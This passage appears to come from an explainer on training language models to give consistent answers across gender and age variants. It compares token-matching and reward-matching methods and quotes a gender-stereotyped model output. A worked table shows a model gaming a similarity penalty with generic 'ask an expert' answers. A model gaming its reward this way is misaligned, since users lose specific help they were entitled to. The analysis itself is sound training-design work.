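Three judge models gave the new method the best scores for consistent substance and tone, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Training the model to match the probabilities of individual tokens did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on full responses. For example, when asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the token-matched model described an "inclusion champion" who integrates a gender perspective into every project. It described the male executive's role as mainly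 about strategy, risk and performance. The average divergence between the token probabilities for the two prompts was only 0.007, yet the judges gave the pair 27 out of 100. A few tokens can change the content of a whole response while having little effect on an average over hundreds of tokens.

No method fully prevented the growth in bias. On a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups ended far wider than it started, even with reward matching. The judges' agreement was only fair, with an average weighted kappa of 0.26 on invariant prompts. Groups can also get different advice when their average rewards are equal. For example, if responses about childcare and stock options both score 8, the penalty is zero even when every woman gets the first and every man gets the second.

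### How a similarity target can reward generic answers

A model can achieve near-perfect similarity by telling everyone, "It depends on your situation, so consider asking an expert." Developers who train for similarity have to make sure that this doesn't pay. Suppose they subtract 25 times the between-variant distance from a quality score out of 10:

| Kind of answer | Quality | Between-variant distance | Training score |
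|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 8 | 0.15 | 4.25 |
| Generic | 5 | 0.01 | 4.75 |

The generic answer scores higher with the penalties applied, but the specific answers may vary just as much for the same person. If so, their distance of 0.15 has nothing to do with identity. Subtracting the within-variant distance before calculating the penalties would then reduce both to about zero, and the specific answer would score higher, 8 to 5.

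That correction doesn't help when a difference is justified. The penalty would still discourage the model from telling only the 60-year-old about colon cancer screening, and the model could avoid the penalty by telling both users or neither. So *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* includes an experiment that applies the penalty only to invariant prompts and trains on dependent ones with the ordinary reward. Judges rated the answers to dependent prompts about as highly as before training, whereas ordinary training on all prompts lowered their ratings. But on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one with ordinary training, so the penalty's effect had partly spread to prompts whose answers should differ.

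A signed outcome measure can fail in a similar way if developers optimise only the gap. If a model recommends a salary of $120,000 for a man and $105,000 for a woman, developers can close the gap by raising hers or lowering his. They should therefore track the quality of the advice for each group as well as the gap.
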